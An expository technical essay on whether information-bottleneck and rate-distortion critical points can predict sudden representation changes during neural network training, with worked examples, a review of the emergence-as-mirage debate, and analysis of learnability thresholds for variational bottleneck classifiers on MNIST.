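# Sudden reorganisations of neural network representations during training, and whether compression tradeoffs predict them

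## What changes suddenly, and what a critical point is

A neural network is a chain of numerical operations. Training adjusts the numbers inside it (the weights) step by step until its outputs fit the data. The fit usually improves gradually, but sometimes the network's internal activity reorganises within a short stretch of steps, after a long period when little seems to change.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, recorded a clear example of sudden change in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The advantage stayed below 0.15 nats early on (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then barely moved.

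Abrupt changes also occur in information theory. As the required fidelity gradually increases, the most compact description of some data that still does a given job changes form at certain exact values. These values can often be calculated in advance, so they might help predict the jumps that occur in training. Whether they do is far from obvious, because they mark changes that happen as required fidelity increases, not as training proceeds.

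### Representations, losses and saddles

A network receives an input X and should predict a target Y. The internal activity Z that it computes from X along the way is called the representation. For example, X could be one of four equally likely pictures (a black cat, a white cat, a black dog, a white dog) and Y the species. A layer of two units that responds (1, 0) to both cats and (0, 1) to both dogs keeps the species and drops the colour. A layer that responds differently to each picture keeps both.

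The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. For classification it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and 0.9 gives 0.11. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With a single weight w and loss (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6, and the next step moves it to 1.08.

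Gradient descent stops at a stationary point, where every slope is zero, but such a point need not be a minimum. At a saddle, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, and a saddle is enough to produce a jump. For example, a model with two weights a and b might output ab, with target 1 and loss (1 − ab)². At a = b = 0, both slopes are zero and the loss is 1. Moving both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.98, while moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to 1.02. If gradient descent starts from a = b = 0.01, with the objective unchanged and the step size fixed at 0.1, the loss is still 0.91 after 17 steps but falls to 0.08 over the next ten. Starting from 0.0001 instead delays the same drop by about 25 steps.

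### Information and critical points

Mutual information, I(A;B), measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit. A perfect copy shares 1 bit with it, a copy that is wrong 10% of the time shares 0.53 bits, and a copy that is wrong half the time shares none. In the picture example, the layer with four responses has I(X;Z) = 2 bits and I(Y;Z) = 1 bit, while the layer that keeps only species has 1 bit of each.

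In rate-distortion theory, the rate is the information that a representation keeps about its source, and the distortion is the average error in reconstructing the source from it. For a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best guess with no information is 0.5, which has a mean squared error of 0.083. One bit recording which half the number is in cuts the error to 0.021, and a second bit cuts it to 0.005.

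The information bottleneck (IB) replaces reconstruction with prediction. It looks for the Z that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z),

where β is the weight on prediction against compression. Larger β permits a richer representation. For the four pictures, a constant Z scores 0, a Z that keeps only species scores 1 − β, and a Z that keeps everything scores 2 − β. The constant wins below β = 1 and species wins above it. Keeping colour never pays, since colour costs a bit and predicts nothing. The value β = 1 is a critical point, meaning a value of the tradeoff parameter at which the form of the optimal solution changes. (Mathematicians often use the same phrase for any point of zero gradient, which is a different thing.)

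The transition in this example is discontinuous, because the best representation switches from 0 bits to 1 bit. Other transitions are continuous. For example, the z that minimises z⁴/4 − (β − 1)z²/2 is zero up to β = 1 and then grows as √(β − 1), reaching 0.1 at β = 1.01 and 0.2 at β = 1.04. A plot of z against β therefore has a kink at β = 1 rather than a jump. Gradient descent also slows near the kink, an effect called critical slowing down. Shrinking a small z by a given factor takes ten times as long at β = 0.99 as at β = 0.9.

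### How researchers detect a reorganisation

A layer's activity may consist of thousands of numbers, so researchers have to summarise it before plotting it against training time. The common summaries measure different properties of that activity.

Class separability compares the distance between the average activities of two classes with the scatter inside each. With a scatter of 1, cats and dogs separate cleanly if their averages are 4 units apart and mostly overlap if they are half a unit apart. Effective rank counts the directions over which activity spreads. One version squares the sum of the variances along the principal directions and divides by the sum of their squares, so variances of 1, 1, 1, 1 give 4, and 10, 1, 1, 1 give 1.6. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports a related collapse in mostly shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. During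 the plateau before a sudden improvement, the internal states for different tokens became nearly parallel.

We can also compare Z on the same inputs at two checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. Comparing unit by unit can mislead, because rotating all the activity changes every unit's values but not the distances between inputs, so good similarity measures ignore rotations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as colour, from a frozen Z. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 95%, the property has become readable from Z, though the network may not use it. Task accuracy is the easiest of these to measure, but it is the least direct measure of Z.

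These measures need not change together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, gives the example of grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after it has fitted the training examples, while the mechanism responsible develops gradually. The survey also describes controlled experiments in which many components of a transformer changed gradually and only their combined effect was abrupt. A jump in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a jump in Z.

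The timing of checkpoints matters as much as the choice of measure. In the two-weight example, copies saved at every step trace a smooth S-shaped curve. Copies saved only at steps 0, 17 and 27 show a plateau followed by an abrupt change, and copies saved only at steps 0 and 50 cannot show whether there was a plateau. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, so they treat the coincidence of two changes in those models as weaker evidence. Logarithmic time axes also make a slow change late in training look steep, because the interval from step 10,000 to step 20,000 takes up the same width as the one from step 10 to step 20.

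Averaging, by contrast, hides jumps. If a thousand small abilities each arrive abruptly but at different times, the total loss can still fall smoothly, so Barez and colleagues warn against treating a smooth loss curve as evidence that no transition occurred. Averaging over several training runs has the same effect when each run jumps at a different step.

### Is the jump only in the score?

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Their target was the claim that large language models suddenly acquire abilities as model size grows. Suppose the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly, and suppose the score counts an answer as correct only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are roughly independent, the score is about p raised to the power L. For a ten-token answer:

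| Probability per token | Chance that all ten are right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply, while the right-hand column, computed from the same models, declines steadily. A small test set strengthens the illusion of a sudden change, because a model with a true success rate of 0.001 will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

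Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced exact-match accuracy with token edit distance (the number of token changes needed to correct the answer), the sharp rise became smooth. When they kept accuracy but generated more test questions, even the small models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier annotator had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. They also produced a jump in image networks by counting an image as reconstructed only when its error fell below a cutoff. They did not claim that real jumps are impossible.

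Their experiments varied model size, but the same arithmetic applies to training steps, so any training jump reported only in exact-match accuracy is open to this objection.

Several replies change the score and still find a sharp change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scores models on two multiple-choice examinations by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, a squared error on the predicted probabilities. Both scores stay flat until the model's general training loss falls below a certain level, then start to improve. However, these results plot the scores against loss rather than training steps, so they don't establish that the change is abrupt over the course of training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small addition models that differ only in their random seed, which fixes the initial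 weights and other chance choices. The models still fall into separate clusters when scored by the largest loss on any single token, a measure with no cutoff.

Other critics question the substitute metrics. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that token edit distance correlates poorly with getting the word right on a word-unscrambling task, so smooth changes in edit distance may have little to do with the ability to unscramble words. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on it, which is below the threshold for emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

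I would put less weight on the word "continuous" than some of these replies do, because raising p to the tenth power is a continuous operation and it creates the illusion in the table. Agreement between measures built in different ways is better evidence, especially when some of them measure the network's internals. Olsson and colleagues' advantage at the 500th token is a difference between two losses, with no all-or-nothing step, and a separate score for a particular internal attention pattern (the induction head) also rose abruptly in the same window. In BERT, an earlier language model, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports an abrupt onset of attention to grammatically related words, followed by a separate abrupt onset of grammatical ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also finds several measures changing abruptly together, but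 some of these, such as word length and vocabulary, describe the model's text and are only indirect evidence about Z.

Some jumps are artefacts of scoring, but others very probably are not. To make it possible to tell which, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, asks that each claim of a jump name the quantity being varied, the distribution of test questions and the score. Even a genuine jump in training is a steep stretch of a finite sequence of small steps, whereas an optimal solution can switch outright at a single value of β.

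### Two axes and three possible bridges

Researchers use "phase transition" both for sudden changes as a tradeoff parameter varies and for sudden changes during training. In the IB and in rate-distortion theory, the horizontal axis is the tradeoff parameter, β. Each value of β defines its own objective, and the curve joins the best solutions to all of them. Researchers trace the curve with a sweep, solving or training separately at many values of β. In ordinary training, the horizontal axis is time. The objective stays the same throughout, and most points along the way are not optimal for any particular objective.

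Neither kind of transition implies the other. At β = 5 the best representation of the four pictures keeps only species, but a network could reach it smoothly or after a long plateau. The two-weight example jumps during training although its objective contains no β. Conversely, a sweep over β can cross a critical point even if every network in it trains without a sudden change.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, face a similar gap. They distinguish sudden changes during training from changes in the Bayesian posterior (the distribution over weights implied by the data and a prior) as the number of examples grows. They hypothesise that the second kind underlies the first and support this with experiments. Using β to predict when a change occurs during training requires a similar link, and there are three candidates.

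In the most direct case, the parameter itself changes during training, as in schemes that vary the weight on compression according to a schedule. This is called annealing if the change is gradual and each solution starts from the previous one. A jump should then occur when the weight crosses a critical value, or somewhat later, because critical slowing down delays the response.

A second possibility is an ordered path, in which the objective stays fixed but training passes near the solutions that would be optimal at successively larger β. In deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear operations, gradient descent from small weights learns strong relations between input and output before weak ones. As β rises, an optimal representation also tends to include the most predictive features first. The two orders might therefore agree, but researchers need to show this for each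 system.

The remaining candidate is a proposal that the layers of a trained network end up near critical points of the IB tradeoff. If true, this would help to locate the final representations, but it would not by itself imply that they got there suddenly.

### What a theory could predict

A successful prediction could mean any of four things, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

- Existence: the network will undergo a jump, as opposed to improving smoothly. Where runs differ by seed, as in the addition models above, the most a theory may offer is a probability.
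- Number: how many jumps there will be. The observed count depends on checkpoint spacing, since two jumps between neighbouring checkpoints look like one.
- Order: which feature or distinction appears first, which next. A theory can get this right while being badly wrong about dates.
- Time: the training step at which each jump occurs.

I expect a pure compression theory to struggle to predict when sudden changes happen. In the two-weight example, starting closer to the saddle delayed the drop by 25 steps but left the best solution unchanged. Step size also affects the timing without changing the best solution. Neither the starting point nor the step size appears in I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z), so a theory that predicts timing also has to account for the training procedure.

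It also matters whether the critical point was calculated before or after the jump was observed, because fitting one to a jump already in the data is much easier than predicting the jump. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signals is retrospective, meaning that researchers study the finished mechanism, build a measure from it, and then apply that measure to saved checkpoints.

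## A compression problem small enough to solve exactly

Critical points can occur without a network, and a source with only two possible values is enough to show where they come from. Suppose the source produces +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a code replaces each value with one of a few code points. Distortion is the mean squared error. If the code has a single point, the best position for it is 0, and the code then carries no information and has an error of 1. A code with points at +1 and −1 has no error but carries one bit. The best tradeoff between information and error depends on β, the weight on fidelity.

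### The equations and the algorithm

Write X for the source and X̂ for the code point that replaces it. (X̂ is the representation here; rate-distortion theory uses this symbol instead of Z.) The best code at a given β minimises

I(X;X̂) + β E[d(X,X̂)],

where d(x,x̂) is the distortion from replacing x with x̂ and E denotes the average. A code is a table of probabilities p(x̂|x), so the same x can go to different code points on different occasions. This randomness is what allows two code points to carry less than a whole bit. Every optimal code satisfies two equations:

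p(x̂|x) = p(x̂) e^(−βd(x,x̂)) / N(x)

p(x̂) = Σₓ p(x) p(x̂|x)

N(x) makes the probabilities for x add up to one. The first equation assigns each source value mostly to code points that are close to it and frequently used, and a larger β favours the close ones more strongly. The second equation computes how often the code uses each point. Each equation depends on the result of the other, so a solution must satisfy both at once.

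The Arimoto-Blahut algorithm finds it by alternating between them:

1. Fix β and give every code point a positive starting weight p(x̂).
2. Compute p(x̂|x) from the first equation.
3. Recompute the weights from the second equation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* that convergence is guaranteed when the source and the code have finitely many values. The basic algorithm keeps the code points fixed. If they can move, each round needs one more step, which places each code point at the average of the source values it replaces, because that is the best position under squared error.

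### Two source points, two code points

Let the two code points sit at +m and −m, each in use half the time. The source value +1 is at squared distance (1 − m)² from one and (1 + m)² from the other, a difference of 4m. The first equation therefore sends +1 to +m with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4βm)). At β = 1 and m = 0.1, for example, this probability is 0.60, so the average of the source values at +0.1 is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the code point moves outwards. In general the average is tanh(2βm), where tanh is an S-shaped function that has slope 1 at zero and levels off at 1. The code points stay put only if

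m = tanh(2βm).

One solution is always m = 0, where the two code points coincide. The right-hand side starts with slope 2β and bends down as m increases. For β up to 0.5, it stays below m at every positive m, so there is no positive solution. For β above 0.5, it starts out steeper than m and later levels off, so there is exactly one positive solution. The critical point is therefore β = 0.5, with one code point up to that value and two above it.

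| β | m | Information kept (bits) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

Beyond β = 0.5, the separated pair gives a lower objective (information in nats plus β times error) than a single point at 0. At β = 0.6, the objective is 0.576 for the pair at ±0.66 and 0.600 for the single point. At β = 0.4, it is 0.44 for the same pair and 0.40 for the single point. For small m, separating the points to ±m changes the objective by about β(1 − 2β)m² + (4/3)β⁴m⁴. The first term changes sign at β = 0.5, as in the z⁴ example above. Adding a third code point doesn't lower the objective at any β.

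The transition is continuous. The information kept is zero up to the critical point, β = 0.5. Just above that point it is about 3(β − 0.5) nats, so its curve has a kink but no jump, while the position m is about √(6(β − 0.5)). m therefore rises much more steeply, reaching 0.24 when β is only 2% above critical. Solving the problem only at β = 0.5 and β = 0.6 would make this look like a jump, just as widely spaced checkpoints can make a continuous change during training look sudden.

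Larger problems have the same kinks. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (Piran, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2020) finds cusps in the mutual information as a function of β at each critical point of the IB. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* also reports sudden jumps in the derivative dI(Y;Z)/dβ and in prediction accuracy.

### Deterministic annealing

The same reasoning applies to any cloud of data points. Put one code point at the mean, then replace it with two, a small distance ε to either side along some direction. If the data have variance v in that direction, the cost changes by about βε²(1 − 2βv). Splitting starts to pay when β exceeds 1/(2v), and it pays first in the direction of greatest variance. If λ is that largest variance, the threshold is

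β = 1/(2λ).

The two-point source has λ = 1, which again gives β = 0.5. A cloud with variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other splits along the long axis at β = 0.125.

*Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* (Rose, 1998) reviews a method built on such splits. The method starts with β small enough that all the code points coincide, then gradually raises it. The code points need a slight nudge at each stage, because points that coincide exactly would never separate. Annealing avoids many poor local optima because it settles the coarse divisions of the data before the fine ones. A clustering algorithm that starts at a high β with randomly placed code points can instead leave two of them sharing one cluster while a third covers two.

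Later splits are harder to calculate than the first because the spread of each cluster depends on where the other clusters are. *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, a Caltech thesis on the method, computes the first critical β exactly and later ones only approximately.

### Why the algorithm slows down

Each round of the two-point algorithm replaces m with tanh(2βm), which for small m multiplies it by about 2β. Below the critical point, β = 0.5, m shrinks towards zero, more slowly as β approaches 0.5. Shrinking it by a factor of 1,000 takes 31 rounds at β = 0.4, 342 at β = 0.49 and about 3,450 at β = 0.499. Above the critical point, m grows, also slowly if β is close to 0.5. Growing from 0.0001 to 0.1 takes 38 rounds at β = 0.6 but only ten at β = 1.

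At β = 1, m then rises from 0.1 to 0.94 in five more rounds. A plot of m against rounds shows a plateau followed by a sudden rise, even though β = 1 is twice the critical value. As in the two-weight example, the plateau occurs because m starts close to a saddle, here at m = 0. The critical value of β determines whether the jump happens, but the starting point again affects when it happens.

*Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems* (Agmon, Benger and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result about this slowness for the basic algorithm, in which the code points don't move. Its example has four source points in the plane, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and four code points. At low β, only the code point with the smallest average distortion has any weight. The other three gain weight one at a time as β rises, so there are three transitions. In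 runs at many values of β, the algorithm needed about ten times more iterations near each transition.

Their explanation uses a matrix A with one row and one column for each code point. To get the entry for code points x̂ and x̂′, pick at random a source value that x̂ replaces, encode it again, and take the probability that it lands on x̂′. The eigenvalues of A are the factors by which it stretches certain special directions, and here they all lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights are slightly off the solution. One iteration multiplies the error along each special direction by one minus the corresponding eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0.5 halves the error each time, while an eigenvalue of 0.01 leaves 99% of it. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue, μ, therefore sets the pace, and reaching an error of ε takes roughly

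ln(1/ε) / (−ln(1 − μ))

iterations. For an error of 10⁻⁹, that is about 200 iterations if μ = 0.1 and about 2,060 if μ = 0.01.

A second result connects μ to the critical points. The number of zero eigenvalues of A equals the number of code points with no weight. When β falls towards a critical value, a code point is about to lose its last weight, so one of the positive eigenvalues must shrink to zero and the iteration count grows without limit.

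The theorem applies when every code point has positive weight and the algorithm starts near the solution. It excludes a negligible set of starting points with no error in the slowest direction. The argument about critical points also assumes that the optimal weights are unique and change continuously with β, so it doesn't cover discontinuous transitions.

Agmon and colleagues also saw some slowing just below the first critical point, which they say they don't fully understand. A likely cause is weight left on unneeded code points. Below a critical point, each iteration multiplies this weight by a factor less than one, but the factor approaches one as β approaches the critical value, so the weight shrinks more slowly. The two-point example behaves similarly, with 2β as the factor.

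### How information bottleneck solutions branch

The IB fits the same framework with a different distortion. Each code point z now stands for a set of probabilities for the target Y, and d(x,z) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p(y|x) to p(y|z). This is the extra loss from predicting Y with z's probabilities when x's are correct. A third equation sets p(y|z) to the average of p(y|x) over the inputs in z, just as a movable code point is set to the average of its source values. The IB is therefore closer to the movable ±m example than to the one with four fixed code points.

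Agmon and colleagues tested the IB version of the algorithm on four inputs with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a target with two values. The probability of the first value is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the four inputs in order. Again there were three transitions, and the algorithm needed at least ten times more iterations near each. The argument for slowing is less rigorous here. Fixing the clusters at their solution for one β leaves an ordinary rate-distortion problem with a critical point at the same place. The IB algorithm also has to find the clusters, so Agmon and colleagues expect it to need at least as many iterations.

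Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, describes two ways in which clusters can disappear continuously as β falls.

- Merging: two clusters come to predict the same probabilities for Y and become one. Read with β rising, this is a split. In Agmon's example, X is a fair coin and Y is a copy of it that is wrong 30% of the time. Two clusters approach each other as β falls and merge at β = 6.25, which is 1 divided by the squared correlation of X and Y (0.4² = 0.16).
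- Vanishing: the weight of a cluster falls to zero while its predictions remain different from those of every other cluster. Read with β rising, a new cluster appears at some distance from the others and gains weight from zero. Agmon finds this more common in practice, since two moving clusters will seldom be in the same place at the same β.

Both are pitchfork bifurcations. A bifurcation is a change in the number of solutions as a parameter varies. In a pitchfork, one solution loses stability where equivalent branches meet it. In the two-point example, m = 0 is the handle, and the two arrangements of the code points, +m and −m, are the outer prongs. Swapping the code points' labels turns one arrangement into the other.

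Parker and Dimitrov (2022), in *Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcations of the Information Bottleneck and Related Problems*, start from this freedom to relabel clusters and conclude that all IB bifurcations are pitchforks. Pitchforks can still produce discontinuous transitions, which the paper relates to subcritical pitchforks. In a subcritical pitchfork, the new branches start out unstable and extend towards smaller β, so a solution that loses stability has no nearby stable branch to move to. The paper also gives criteria for detecting these bifurcations.

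Agmon agrees about the continuous cases but argues that discontinuous ones can happen differently, when two separate solutions swap places as the optimum. With the four pictures of cats and dogs, for example, the constant representation and the species representation satisfy the IB equations on both sides of β = 1, and only their ranking changes there. At β = 1 exactly, any mixture of the two is equally good, such as keeping the species for a random 30% of pictures and nothing for the rest. On a plot of I(Y;Z) against I(X;Z), these mixtures form a straight segment joining the two solutions. Agmon suggests that Parker and Dimitrov found only pitchfork bifurcations because their mathematical tools are designed for problems with a symmetry, and an exchange like this one need not break the relabelling symmetry.

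This exchange at β = 1 occurs whenever the label is a fixed function of the input, as it is in many classification tasks. A representation can't share more information with Y than with X, so the IB objective is never below (1 − β)I(Y;Z). The best choice is to keep nothing when β is below 1 and to keep the label exactly when β is above 1. A task with noise-free labels therefore has only one critical point, however many classes it has. An IB theory can predict a series of transitions only if the labels are uncertain given the input, so Piran and colleagues assume a noise model when the labels are deterministic.

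### Seeing a critical point in advance

Agmon's method for following an IB solution starts at a high β and gradually lowers it. Differentiating the IB equations with respect to β gives the direction in which the solution moves, so the method takes a small step in that direction and repeats. When a cluster's weight gets close to zero, or two clusters become nearly identical, the method removes one cluster and continues with the simpler solution.

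Working upwards would be harder because a cluster that is about to appear has no weight yet, so its position has no effect on the objective. We therefore can't use derivatives taken at the simpler solution to find where it will appear. In Agmon and colleagues' four-input problem, testing whether a single cluster becomes unstable to splitting in place gives a threshold of about β = 5.2. But adding a very small second cluster just for the fourth input already improves the objective at about β = 4.7, because per unit of weight it adds 2.30 nats of information about X and 0.49 nats about Y.

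The threshold β = 1/(2λ) has the same limitation, because it also tests only for a split in place. If the data are skewed, a new code point some distance away can become worthwhile earlier. Finding such a transition from the side with fewer clusters requires searching every position a new cluster could take. A network that gains distinctions during training approaches from this side, so its jumps are harder to predict from its state beforehand.

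Counting the transitions can be difficult too. The best IB solution never loses clusters as β rises, but in rate-distortion problems with fixed code points, the number in use can fall as well as rise. The final number of code points may therefore understate the number of transitions. Gaussian data are an exception, because formulas give all the critical values of β for the IB.

### What carries over to gradient training

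The Arimoto-Blahut algorithm needs a table of all possible inputs. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, which is too many to list. Wu and colleagues describe the usual alternative of training networks by gradient descent on approximations of the objective. Critical slowing down has been proved for the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm, but Agmon and colleagues say it is unclear whether stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random samples of the data) should slow down in the same way.

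They do give a reason to expect some slowing. Near a critical point, the objective becomes flat in at least one direction around the optimum, and any gradient method makes slow progress when its error lies along a flat direction. But an approximate objective may keep the network too far from the optimal code for this to matter, or the network may follow different dynamics.

Gradient descent does slow down in the two-point example. If the assignments are always optimal for the current m, the cost is β(1 + m²) − ln cosh(2βm), and a gradient step of size 1/(2β) takes m to exactly tanh(2βm). The algorithm with movable code points is therefore a form of gradient descent, and it slows near β = 0.5 for the reason Agmon and colleagues give. However, this calculation has only one adjustable number and no sampling noise, so it is weak evidence about networks.

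## Image classifiers trained with an information bottleneck penalty

In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019), Wu, Fischer and colleagues calculated the β at which a network trained on an approximate IB objective should begin to learn anything. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) extended the calculation to later transitions. Both papers compare the calculated values with the behaviour of trained image classifiers, so they test fairly directly whether critical points can be predicted in networks.

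### The variational bottleneck

The networks use a method from Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. An encoder network takes an image x and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and Z is a random draw from it. A decoder network takes Z and outputs a probability q(y|z) for each label. In the form that *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) gives, with β on the prediction term, the loss is the average of

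KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) − β ln q(y|z).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and r(z) is a reference distribution that is the same for every image, often a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term penalises the encoder for making Z depend on the image. This penalty is zero if the encoder outputs r(z) for every image, but then Z contains no information about the image and is useless for classification. The second term is the usual classification loss multiplied by β.

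The first term is never smaller than I(X;Z), and the classification loss is never smaller than the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known, so the whole loss is an upper bound on the IB objective, apart from a constant. The gap can be large. If Z is a single number with variance 1 and mean +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, the first term is 2²/2 = 2 nats, although Z can carry at most 0.69 nats of information about the species. With means of ±0.1, the first term and the true information are both about 0.005 nats. The approximation is therefore good when Z has only just begun to carry information, which is a reason to expect better predictions for the first transition than for later ones.

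### When a constant representation becomes unstable

A constant representation Z is a stationary point of the information bottleneck objective at every β. Wu and colleagues call a dataset learnable at a given β if some other Z does better. A dataset learnable at one β is also learnable at every larger β, so there is a single threshold for learnability.

Take images of zeros and ones in equal numbers, and flip 20% of the labels at random. Let Z have two values, a and b. Zeros produce a with probability (1 + ε)/2 and ones with probability (1 − ε)/2, where ε is small. This Z carries about ε²/2 nats about the image. Among images labelled "0", 80% are zeros and 20% are ones, so the lean towards a is only 0.8ε − 0.2ε = 0.6ε. The information about the label is therefore about 0.36ε²/2 nats, and the objective changes by

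(ε²/2)(1 − 0.36β).

This is negative when β exceeds 1/0.36, or about 2.78. Below that value, a small change to the constant Z makes the objective worse, but above it the constant Z is a saddle point.

Wu and Fischer apply the same argument to any optimal representation. They multiply p(z|x) by 1 + εr(z|x), where r is any pattern of changes that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. At an optimum, the part of the change proportional to ε is zero. The part proportional to ε², called the second variation, is

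(ε²/2)[(A − C) − β(B − C)].

A is the average of r² over images and values of z. To get B, average r over the images that share both a label and a value of z, then square. To get C, average over all the images that share a value of z, then square. A − C measures the added information about the image and B − C the added information about the label. G is the smallest value of (A − C)/(B − C) over all patterns r. In other words, it is the least information about X that a small change must add for each extra nat about Y. The representation is stable as long as β is below G, so a transition occurs when

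G = β.

### The link to maximal correlation

Wu and Fischer prove that, under a technical condition, G simplifies to 1/ρ², where ρ is the maximal correlation between X and Y that remains once Z is known. Maximal correlation is the largest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y.

For the zeros and ones, let f be +1 for an image of a zero and −1 for an image of a one, and let g be +1 for the label "0" and −1 for the label "1". They agree 80% of the time, so their correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. No other functions do better, because the image affects the label only through its digit. The threshold is again 1/0.36. If the flip rate is p, it is 1/(1 − 2p)²:

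| Labels flipped | Maximal correlation | Threshold β |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.56 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.78 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

The β in the 30% row matches the β at which Agmon's two clusters merge. Wu and colleagues mention transitions at a β of about 500 under heavy noise, and the formula gives that value for a flip rate just under 48%.

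The correlation left once Z is known, ρ, is the largest maximal correlation between image and label within any group of images that the encoder sends to the same value z. If Z already separates zeros from ones, each group contains one digit and the label flips inside it are random, so nothing is left to learn. With more classes, some groups may still contain several. The next transition splits the group with the strongest remaining correlation, so classes with cleaner labels should generally separate first.

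The argument covers only small changes, so a better representation may exist far away, as in the four-input problem from the previous section. Wu and colleagues show that the exact learning threshold is 1 divided by the largest ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) that any Z can achieve. This threshold is never above 1/ρ², so learning should become worthwhile by 1/ρ² at the latest. The two values are equal for two equally common classes with symmetric flips.

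### The algorithm

Wu and Fischer turn the condition G = β into a procedure that needs only one trained network:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with the same encoder architecture, and record its label probabilities p(y|x) for every training image.
2. Treat the training images as a finite list and solve the IB at the current β with an algorithm of the Arimoto-Blahut type. The first β is 1.
3. For each z, build a matrix with entries p(x,y|z)/√(p(x|z)p(y|z)). Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches certain special directions. The largest is always 1, and the second largest is the maximal correlation in that group. Take the highest such correlation over all groups, square it and invert it to get G.
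4. Use G as the new β and go back to step 2. When β stops changing, record it as a transition, raise it slightly and continue.

If we group the zeros and ones by digit, the matrix has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, and its singular values are 1 and 0.6. The procedure moves from β = 1 to 2.78 without needing to examine the values in between, finds that a constant Z is still optimal at 2.78, and records a transition.

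The earlier paper has a cruder method for the first transition only. It searches for a group of images that, once separated from the rest, gives the lowest threshold. If the group makes up a fraction s of the data, the threshold is

(1/s − 1) / (Σ_y p(y|group)²/p(y) − 1).

This is low for a large group whose labels are reliable and rare outside the group. When Wu and colleagues optimised a more flexible version on all ten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the easily recognised digits separated from the rest.

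### The onset of learning: 2.78 against 3.25

Wu and colleagues trained variational bottleneck networks on MNIST zeros and ones with 20% of the labels flipped, at many values of β. Accuracy on the true labels stayed at chance up to β = 3.25 and then rose sharply. That is about 17% above the predicted threshold, 1/ρ² = 2.78. The looseness of the bound can't explain the gap, because 1/ρ² can only overestimate the true threshold.

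In general, they attribute late onsets to overlap between the classes, or to a network too limited to separate them, which has the same effect. As evidence, they report that encoders with 128 units per hidden layer started learning at a higher β than encoders with 512.

Capacity probably had some effect, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A threshold of 3.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.555 instead of 0.6. To lower the correlation that much, the network would have to confuse about 4% of the digits, and even small networks normally tell zeros from ones far more reliably than that.

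Critical slowing down is another possible explanation, since a network that starts near the constant Z may take a long time to leave it when β is just above 2.78. The step size in the MNIST experiments also shrank to about a twentieth of its initial value over 2,000 passes through the data. Starting some networks from a solution found at a larger β would help separate the two explanations, since those networks wouldn't have to escape a constant Z.

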